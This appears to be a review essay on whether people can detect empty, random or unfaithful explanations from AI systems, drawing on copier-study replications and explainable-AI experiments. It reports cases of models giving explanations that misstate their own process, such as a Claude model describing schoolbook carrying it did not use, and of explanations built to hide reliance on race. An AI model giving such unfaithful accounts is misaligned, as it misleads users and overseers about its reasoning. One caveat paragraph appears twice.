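# Can users tell when an AI system's explanation is empty, random or unfaithful?

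## What is an unfaithful explanation, and what counts as detecting one?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. A lender's software may list the parts of an application that counted against the applicant, and a chatbot may add a paragraph of reasons to its answer. Developers supply these explanations partly because they hope people will follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. That works only if the explanations are good, or if people can tell when they are bad.

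Explanations fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. An empty explanation is phrased like a reason but has no content. An unfaithful explanation gives reasons other than the ones that produced the output. An explanation can also justify a wrong answer, even while accurately describing how the system reached it. A person who notices one of these failures may still miss the others.

### The formats

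A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people saw tweets that a program had classified as offensive or inoffensive. Some of the tweets had four words coloured to mark what had decided the classification. The equivalent for a photograph leaves only the decisive patches visible.

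Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a mock nutrition app with a line or two of justification beside each request for personal details. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which people read whole paragraphs on why a program had picked a song as a winner or loser of the Eurovision Song Contest.

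A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer. It tends to read like someone thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and sudden realisations. Attributions and written reasons usually come after the output, whereas a trace comes first and the model's later words partly depend on it. The trace is therefore part of the process that produces the answer, but readers may still be unable to tell from it how that process ran. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested directly whether they can.

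### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the system produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a model, its explanations will sound like a person's reasons, but nothing ensures that they report what produced the model's output.

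A navigation app that steers a driver away from a bridge gives all four combinations:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The app avoids the bridge because of a traffic jam. The screen shows "heavy traffic on the bridge". | The app avoids the bridge because its map lists it, wrongly, as a footpath. The screen shows "bridge is a footpath". |
| **Unfaithful** | The app avoids the bridge because a petrol station on the other route pays for visits. The screen shows "heavy traffic on the bridge". | The app avoids the bridge because of a traffic jam. The screen shows "today is Tuesday". |

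The driver reads the same words in both cells of the left-hand column. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the reasons beside it and takes them for the program's real ones.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read approximates the model and loses information, so there is always some input on which the explanation and the model disagree. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its use. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the results of the indirect tests they rely on vary with the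 task and the model. Most experimenters avoid this problem by using explanations they deliberately made bad.

### Kinds of defective explanation

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. One from the nutrition app reads, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Eiband and colleagues took the idea from a 1978 experiment in which people let a stranger go first at a copier for an equally empty reason. Placebic explanations fit the table badly because "unfaithful" implies a false statement, and this one is empty but not false. The nutrition app was a click-through mock-up with no algorithm, so its "real" explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and body-mass index, were informative but had no computation to be faithful to.

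A random explanation has the same format as a real one, but its content is chosen by chance. Papenmeier and colleagues, for example, coloured four words drawn at random from each tweet. Such explanations count as unfaithful, though some will look sensible or be partly right by luck. To test how faithful the explanations were, the researchers cut each tweet down to its four coloured words and ran the program again. Their most accurate program gave the same label as before 98% of the time with properly selected words and 74% of the time with random words, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

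Fabricated explanations are plausible texts written without knowledge of how the output was produced. Spillner and colleagues, who call them "bogus", picked a random line from a song's lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had most influenced the prediction, and asked for an explanation. No prediction model existed, and the explanations were plausible but unfaithful by design.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define misleading explanations by their effect on people. They ask two yes-or-no questions, whether a user trusts a model after seeing the explanation and whether the model deserves trust, and call the explanation misleading if the answers differ. This definition includes explanations that make people distrust a sound system, but they worry about explanations that lead people to trust a system they would distrust if they knew how it works.

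Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can be misleading even if it scores perfectly on fidelity, a common quality measure. Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. An explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead because different inputs can carry the same information. For example, a bail model might rely on race in a city where race can be inferred from neighbourhood and housing together. A list of rules that mentions only neighbourhood and housing could then match the model's output for every defendant, without showing the judge that the model relies on race, which is what the judge most needs to know.

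### Right answers with wrong reasons, and the reverse

An AI system can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation of how it reached the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes an example. Researchers examined the internal computation of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had done so, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do them some other way. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so this is strong evidence of a mismatch but not a complete account of it.

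An older paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gives an example of the reverse case, a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the attribution for that photograph highlighted the snow. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and the same students answered twice with no comparison group, but the direction is clear. The explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier had a poor reason for calling the husky a wolf. If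 a developer had revised the explanation to sound convincing, it would have lost that value.

The accuracy of an answer and the faithfulness of its explanation need separate checks. Noticing that an answer is wrong doesn't count as detecting an unfaithful explanation. A user who rightly rejects an unfaithful explanation may also reject a correct answer.

### What "detecting" can mean

Researchers have used "noticing" a bad explanation to mean at least three different things: people report less trust in a questionnaire, they follow the system less, or they can say which explanation is genuine.

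It is well known that people's questionnaire answers can differ from their behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of the field by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Papenmeier and colleagues measured both. Their participants labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with the program's verdicts in view, and the researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct label for the program's wrong one. With the most accurate program, average reported trust was 2.7 both for people who saw random highlights and for people who saw properly selected ones, against 3.0 for people who saw none. People switched to the wrong label in 36% of the possible cases with selected highlights, 17% with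 random highlights and 6% with no highlights. The questionnaire therefore gave no sign that people could tell random highlights from selected ones, though their behaviour suggests they may have. I would not rely on those percentages, because such an accurate program gave each person only about one chance to be misled, and the researchers themselves call the measure ambiguous.

Those percentages are not very reliable because the program was so accurate that each person had about one chance to be misled. The researchers also call the measure ambiguous.

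Spillner and colleagues found a split in the other direction. Of 40 people who read fabricated reasons, 7 switched to the program's choice at least once, compared with 10 of 40 who saw predictions alone. Yet the readers of fabricated reasons gave slightly higher trust scores (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and none of these differences is statistically reliable. More tellingly, no participant remarked that some of the paragraphs praised the singer's delivery, although participants had read that the program worked from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

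Even well-judged reliance does not prove that people have recognised a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was false.

The remaining method is to ask people directly. Levy and colleagues gave 80 people 50 questions about reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems. Each question marked one sentence in a trace and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, cause it to change. The researchers knew the answer because they had made the deletions and rerun the model. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This tests only whether readers can recover how a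 trace works, which they would need to do before they could spot a false impression of it.

The Eurovision participants did not understand the program, but they knew what information it had, and that was enough to expose some of the paragraphs. Jacovi and Goldberg would call it hopeless to ask people to judge explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. That seems too strong, given what the Eurovision participants managed.

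### Separating detection from general suspicion

A person who rejects every explanation will catch all the unfaithful ones, but will also reject the faithful ones. Visser and colleagues make the same point about trust. Lowering it across the board makes people less likely to follow a system when it is wrong (overreliance), but also when it is right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, cannot show whether a design has only changed how much evidence people demand.

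Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, pulls the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. Ask a user to flag explanations as unfaithful. The hit rate is the share of unfaithful explanations that the user flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful ones that the user flags by mistake. Sensitivity is then

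d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the user cannot tell the two kinds apart. The general tendency to flag has its own measure, the criterion c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. A negative c means a readiness to flag.

Take two users:

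| | Flags unfaithful | Flags faithful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 60% | 50% | 0.253 − 0 ≈ 0.25 | −0.13 |
| User B | 90% | 85% | 1.282 − 1.036 ≈ 0.25 | −1.16 |

The two users are equally poor at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, even though User B looks far more alert and would seem very successful in a study that counted only hits. If shown one of each side by side, either user would pick out the unfaithful one about 57% of the time. By comparison, the worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a correct choice in about 92% of side-by-side pairs.

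User B's blanket suspicion can be a sensible policy, though it doesn't count as detection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold based on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If half of all explanations are unfaithful, and missing one is a third worse than doubting a sound one, user B's threshold is the right one for someone with so little ability to tell the two kinds apart.

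The same confusion has arisen in research on fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of two games designed to teach people to spot fake stories, and found that players called more stories false, including real ones, without getting better at telling real from fake. A later, larger pooled analysis found that such training did improve discrimination. Counting only the fake stories people caught could not have shown that improvement.

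The formula assumes that people's impressions of faithful and unfaithful explanations both follow normal curves with equal spread, which researchers can't confirm from yes-or-no answers alone. It also fails when someone flags everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common correction adjusts only those extreme rates, by half a flag, so five out of five becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Another adjusts every rate by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of explanations, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

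A simpler design shows people a genuine explanation beside a fake and asks them to choose, which removes the criterion. In the tweet, nutrition and Eurovision experiments, no participant judged faithful and unfaithful explanations against each other, so none of the three yields a d′. The test by Levy and colleagues required a choice among four options. On the standard assumptions, its result of 29% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15, which is lower than either user's in the table.

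## Do people accept empty reasons from other people?

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) asked how much of ordinary social life people get through without paying attention to what others tell them. They suspected that people often agree to a request as long as it sounds like a normal one.

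### The copier experiment

An experimenter sat in the library of the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, within sight of the copier. When someone put papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. Each of the 120 people in the study heard one of three requests, assigned at random:

- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
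- Empty reason: the same words, plus "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same words, plus "because I'm in a rush".

Everyone who wants a copier has to make copies, so the empty reason added no information.

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if that person had fewer.

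| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| **Large favour** | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it made no difference when the favour was large. The real reason still seemed to help with large favours, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

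These percentages come from so few people that the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates a standard error of 14 percentage points for that 33-point gap, which puts it only just over two standard errors from zero. With small and large favours pooled, agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason's advantage is then 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The two rows of the table are also hard to compare, because the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought. People with long copying jobs were more likely to end up in the small-favour row, and they may have differed in other ways.

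Popular accounts usually leave out the second row, in which three out of four people refused to do a large favour when given the empty reason. Gelman quotes two such accounts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation, and a recent business book credits the result to the power of the word "because".

### The automatic rule

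Langer and colleagues explain the result with the idea of a script, a familiar sequence of events that people can act out without thinking. They write the script for favours as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply", where any words in the form of a reason can serve as Y. If people had attended to the content, the empty reason should have worked no better than no reason, because the two requests carry the same information. Instead it worked as well as the real one. When a favour takes more effort, people have a motive to listen properly, and they stop following the script.

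The researchers looked for the same habit in written messages. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only a request to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form. By the researchers' own figures, that difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

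Another experiment, in which researchers posted people a pointless questionnaire, gave less consistent results. Doctors returned it more often when the covering letter had the form the researchers thought normal (55% against 32%), but people picked from the telephone directory returned it less often (20% against 37%). The researchers suggested afterwards that such people were used to different kinds of letters. That may be true, but this result gives their account little support, because the account could explain either result.

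The researchers recorded only whether people agreed, so none of this shows that the empty reason fooled anyone. Someone at the copier could notice that "because I have to make copies" was no reason and still step aside, since the wait was short and the longer request perhaps sounded more polite. The researchers concede that people may have been thinking, but about something other than the reason.

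### Folkes's objection and the reply

If the rule is automatic, a poor reason should work as well as a good one, at least for small favours. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested this at copying machines. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick". Folkes argues that people consider whether the person asking could control the problem, as with impatience but not illness.

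Two more copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests from 1978. The controllable reasons again got less compliance, and neither study reproduced the original result. In a fourth study, Folkes told 69 undergraduates to think carefully about the requests, and their pattern of compliance suggested they had weighed the content. Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear in such exchanges.

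The first study is weaker evidence against Langer and colleagues than it looks, because it tested a bad reason rather than an empty one. From "I don't want to wait", the listener learns that the speaker has no pressing need. People might well notice that and still fail to notice when a reason is empty. The two failures to reproduce the original result are stronger evidence, though their samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

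Gelman quotes a reply in which Langer and colleagues stood by their position: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." On this reading, the main finding of the 1978 study was the contrast between small and large favours. As Gelman points out, that is a much weaker claim than the one usually cited, and the data barely support it. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19.

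The reply also makes the theory harder to test. If people are only sometimes mindless, a failed replication counts against the theory only if the theory predicts beforehand when they will be. In *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer describes mindlessness as relying too heavily on categories and distinctions drawn in the past, and so missing what is new in a situation. This doesn't let an experimenter predict when mindlessness will occur. The size of the favour is still the most usable condition from the original study.

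### Later replications

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, looked for later tests and found only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues. The replication had 163 participants, 34 of whom the researchers excluded. An empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with no reason, and a real reason raised it by 0.69. In the original experiment, giving a reason raised compliance by 0.87 standard deviations for small favours and 0.13 for large ones.

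Replications that followed the original study less closely found smaller effects. One found an effect of 0.43 or 0.22 for small requests, depending on whether the calculation includes an extra group. Another found 0.15 for small requests and 0.21 for large ones, so there was no sign that reasons work better for small requests. Heino and colleagues calculate a combined effect of almost exactly zero for Folkes's studies.

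Their own experiment involved Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear an activity monitor for a week. Of these, 280 accepted daily text reminders. About half got reminders that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", and the rest got plain ones. The median student wore the monitor for 4,808 minutes in the group given reasons and 4,909 minutes in the other group. The results rule out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations. However, the students had already agreed to take part, some may not have read the messages, and the reasons were closer to flattery than to "I have to make copies". The experiment is therefore better evidence against the claim that the word "because" persuades people in general than against the copier result.

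These studies suggest that an empty reason can help with a small request made face to face, but probably by less than the famous difference between 60% and 93%. The evidence that the effect disappears for large requests is even weaker.

### Empty explanations with neuroscience added

A 2008 study of explanations in psychology, by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, asked people to judge the reasons they were given, which the copier study did not do. Participants read about a research finding, then rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones repeated the finding in other words, much like "because I have to make copies".

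One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which was irrelevant because naming a part of the brain doesn't explain why the mistake happens.

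The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones, so even novices had some sense that the bad ones were lacking. Adding neuroscience to the bad explanations raised their ratings among novices and students, but not among experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

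Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) point out a flaw in the materials in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. The added neuroscience made the explanations longer and broke up the circular sentence, which may have made the circularity harder to see. They moved the neuroscience to the end and ran four experiments with 385 students. The neuroscience still raised ratings, and it raised them more than irrelevant social science or irrelevant material from other "hard" sciences did. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible.

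Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, measured how much quality, superfluous neuroscience and extra length each affected people's ratings of explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones on average. That was about three times the effect of adding neuroscience (0.23 points) or length (0.22 points). In a second study, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

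Later work supports the basic effect. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, found that neuroscience had a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reported an online study of 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors. Neuroscience mainly impressed those with less training, and experts rated bad explanations lower when neuroscience was included. Yet good explanations scored only slightly higher than bad ones overall (0.89 against 0.20 on the same scale), and the gap was not reliably wider among experts. Some experts gave a circular explanation two or three points out of a possible three. Their training seems to have made them wary of irrelevant neuroscience without making them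 much better at noticing that an explanation was empty. However, an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues found a much wider gap among experts (1.53 against −0.66), so it is still unclear how much expertise helps people notice empty explanations.

Inattention alone can't account for these results, since the participants' whole task was to judge the explanation. People who examine a bare restatement rate it poorly, but adding technical detail can raise its rating somewhat, especially among readers who don't know the subject.

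### What this predicts for software

If the copier result carries over to programs, an empty reason from one should persuade people only when little is at stake. Eiband and colleagues chose a nutrition app because it resembled the small favour in the copier study, and they left riskier decisions, such as those in medicine, to later research. Langer and colleagues expected people to think more than usual when they know they are in an experiment, so laboratory tests may understate the effect.

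However, "stakes" can mean either the effort of complying with a request or the consequences of doing so. At the copier, people who complied had to wait, whether or not the reason was any good. With software, following a recommendation may take one click, and the harm comes later if the recommendation is wrong. Langer and colleagues tied careful thought to the effort of complying. On a strict reading of their account, an empty reason could still work for a serious medical decision if accepting the program's advice is easy. It should fail there only if the possible consequences make people as attentive as a long wait at the copier did.

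## Do empty explanations raise trust in software?

The usual test uses the design of the copier experiment. A program gives everyone the same recommendations, but some people get no explanation, some get an empty ("placebic") one and some get a real one.

### Four experiments

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues ran what they believed was the first such test, with ten people in each group. Participants used the mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if that did not affect the result too much, but the app recommended salad for lunch.

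In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website for practising mathematics. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more. Unlike the nutrition app, Wiski had a working algorithm, which chose exercises close to the pupil's level and used the records of similar pupils to estimate how many attempts each exercise would take. The real explanation gave this estimate and a chart of how many attempts other pupils had needed, so it was at least partly faithful.

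Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught about 100 people recruited online two chess tactics: the fork, in which a piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When people chose a wrong move in the practice puzzles, a program recommended the right one, with or without an explanation. The participants then solved test puzzles without help.

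In a larger experiment, described in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer, then did ten more for a bonus that shrank with every year of error.

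The explanations looked like this:

| | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| **Nutrition** | "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account." | These details are "necessary because the algorithm uses them to calculate several numbers", such as a minimum calorie intake. |
| **Mathematics** | Wiski recommends this exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". | "Wiski expects that you will need 1 or 2 attempts", judging by your results and other pupils'. |
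| **Chess** | "This move is the most advantageous." | "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." |
| **Pensions** | "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." | "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", which raises the monthly payments. |

The researchers wrote the chess and pension explanations themselves, to teach people why a move or an age was a good choice. The two experiments therefore test whether people can tell an informative explanation from an empty one, and provide little evidence about whether people can recognize an unfaithful one.

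### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

The nutrition app gave the clearest sign that empty explanations raise trust. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic (empty) explanations and 5 with real ones. On the other four trust questions, the placebic and real groups had the same median. Eight of the ten people who read placebic explanations agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable, as did nine of the ten who read real ones. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so unfamiliarity with computers can't explain these results.

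Ooge and colleagues did not find the same thing. Pupils who saw placebic explanations gave ratings that were not reliably different from those of pupils who saw none, and their median ratings of the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. Real explanations did better than placebic ones on some measures but not on others:

- **Reliably higher with real explanations:** competence, trusting beliefs (an average of competence, benevolence and integrity), perceived transparency, and an overall trust score.
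- **No reliable difference:** benevolence and integrity taken separately, intention to return to the site, and a single question about whether pupils trusted the recommendations.

The overall score partly measures whether pupils noticed an explanation, because perceived transparency is one of its three components. The difference in competence is harder to dismiss. The reported effect on the single trust question, the closest match to the question about the nutrition app, favours the placebic group. That fits badly with the paper's other comparisons, so the sign may be reversed, but the difference is not significant either way.

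Some pupils clearly saw that the explanation was empty. One complained that "Wiski just says calculated by the algorithm". Another accepted it, writing "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Ooge and colleagues conclude that most pupils noticed the emptiness, but their evidence is optional written comments, which are not very dependable. For example, two pupils who had received no explanation wrote as though they had, and one of them praised it.

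The two groups also disagree about whether designers should use placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues suggest that one could serve as a placeholder until a program knows enough about a new user to give a real explanation. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it may make a site seem less honest. Their data give only weak support for that concern, since the placebic group's ratings of the site's integrity did not differ significantly from those of the group with no explanation.

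In the chess experiment, satisfaction did not differ reliably between people who got real explanations, placebic explanations or none, and if anything people without explanations were the most satisfied. Nor did people rate the real explanations as more helpful than the placebic ones. These results don't support Shymanski and colleagues' prediction that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than none, or the claim in their abstract that most explanations will increase satisfaction "regardless of quality or correctness". They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. That is plausible, but in the pension experiment, too, people were no more satisfied with their practice session after placebic explanations than after none.

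Only the smallest of the four experiments found that people rated a program more highly when it gave empty reasons. This may be because people are more forgiving of an empty reason when it comes from a person. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust when people believed a human had given them, but not when they believed a machine had. They also cite a 2022 study of comment moderation by Lee and colleagues, in which placebic explanations made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased. If this pattern is general, the copier result applies only weakly to software.

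A separate question is whether people rate empty explanations differently from real ones. Most of these experiments were too small to show that no difference existed, even if they found none. In the pension experiment, which had 63 people in each group, the researchers tested directly for equivalence, counting two groups as equivalent if their ratings were within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the program was equivalent for placebic and real explanations, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

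This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that the two kinds of explanation were "equally satisfying". Two of the three statements used for the score were about enjoying the program, and only one was about its explanations. People also rated statements about whether the explanations had helped. Those who had real explanations gave ratings about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the data neither established a difference nor ruled one out. People may therefore have had some sense of which explanations were useful, even if their ratings of enjoyment didn't show it.

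### Following the recommendation

Eiband and colleagues also recorded whether participants chose the salad for a mother who disliked it. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it. Four of the ten people given placebic explanations did, as did four of the ten given real ones.

This looks like the copier result again, but the placebic text also contained a promise, "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", before the empty reason that the algorithm had calculated it. The promise was relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if the alternatives would set back her progress a lot. The four people who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. The group without explanations apparently saw no such promise, so the placebic group may have responded to the promise rather than the reason. The numbers are also tiny, and a split as uneven as 0 against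 4 would occur about 9% of the time if explanations made no difference.

The same number of people chose salad in both groups, but their reasons differed. In the placebic group, three of the six who refused the salad said they had too little information to override the mother's wishes, which comes close to noticing that the explanation was empty. The real explanations included the program's high certainty, which gave people something to weigh. Those in the real group who chose salad pointed to that certainty, while five others saw it but judged the alternatives nearly as good.

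Pupils using Wiski also followed more recommendations when they saw an explanation of either kind. A randomly chosen pupil from the placebic group had about a 73% chance of accepting more recommendations than one from the group with no explanation, even though the two groups' trust ratings did not reliably differ. However, accepting an exercise carried almost no risk, and pupils mostly took whichever exercise came first. Ooge and colleagues suggest that pupils without explanations may have gone back to the full list because it labelled exercises as easy, average or hard, which was a kind of explanation.

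A larger experiment found no such general effect. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people blurred photographs with labels from a simulated image classifier, and asked how much they agreed with each label. The placebic explanation was "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy." The meaningful explanation mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Because no classifier existed, the researchers fabricated the meaningful explanations, using details from other people's descriptions of the photographs.

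The effect depended on the person. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more when there was no explanation, and so did people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Placebic and meaningful explanations changed these relationships by similar amounts, which suggests that the presence of extra text mattered more than its content. Pias and colleagues recommend that designers leave out explanations for such users, but this advice treats agreement as the goal even though a fifth of the labels in the experiment were wrong.

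### When more is at stake

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Choosing when to draw a pension is a serious decision, but participants in the pension experiment made it for imaginary retirees. Eiband and colleagues wanted tests with higher stakes, which later work has only partly provided.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, published in October 2026, reports a study of more realistic work. Participants used a prototype that gives advice on nurses' shifts, with and without explanations. They welcomed the explanations, but did not accept more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less time looking at the shift plan. The researchers conclude that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. The reported comparison is between advice with real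 explanations and advice with none, so it doesn't show whether empty explanations would have the same effect, which would be worrying.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of household electricity use forecasts on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised reported confidence. A control using explanations of a different forecast suggested that this increase came from the presence of text rather than its content, though the control text was irrelevant, not empty. The result is a reason to run the experiment on people, but it can't replace that experiment.

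### Learning from the explanation

Tests of what people learned separated real explanations from empty ones much better than ratings did. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle by the number of moves a person tried and the time taken:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

In the test, people who had practised with real explanations scored 0.129 on average, compared with 0.102 for those who had practised with placebic ones and 0.110 for those who had practised with none. Each puzzle needed two correct moves. Someone who made no mistakes would score 0.129 by finishing in 30 seconds and 0.102 by finishing in 48.

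The placebic group had done best during practice, with an average score of 0.130, but its score fell by 21% once the program's help was gone. The score of the group given real explanations rose slightly. The researchers think the empty explanations gave people confidence without knowledge, though they did not measure confidence.

The chess scores need some caution. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Removing attempts for poor performance can distort a comparison if it affects the groups differently. Real explanations also reliably beat placebic ones but did not reliably beat no explanation.

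The pension experiment gives firmer evidence. In the test, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between real and placebic explanations was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). The real group also earned larger bonuses than the other two groups, and the placebic group did no better than the group with no explanation. Since everyone had seen the correct ages during practice, the advantage must have come from the reasons in the real explanations.

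People rated the two kinds of explanation about equally satisfying, but their test scores show that only one kind taught them anything. A better score doesn't mean that anyone detected an empty explanation. People can learn from "this person has a long lifespan" without asking whether it is a good explanation, and those who read the placebic version can fail to learn without noticing that anything was missing.

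Ratings and learning were somewhat related. In the pension experiment, people who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating). The explanations may have helped these people do well. Or these people may have credited the explanations for their own success, since the test had shown them their error and bonus on every answer before they filled in the questionnaire.

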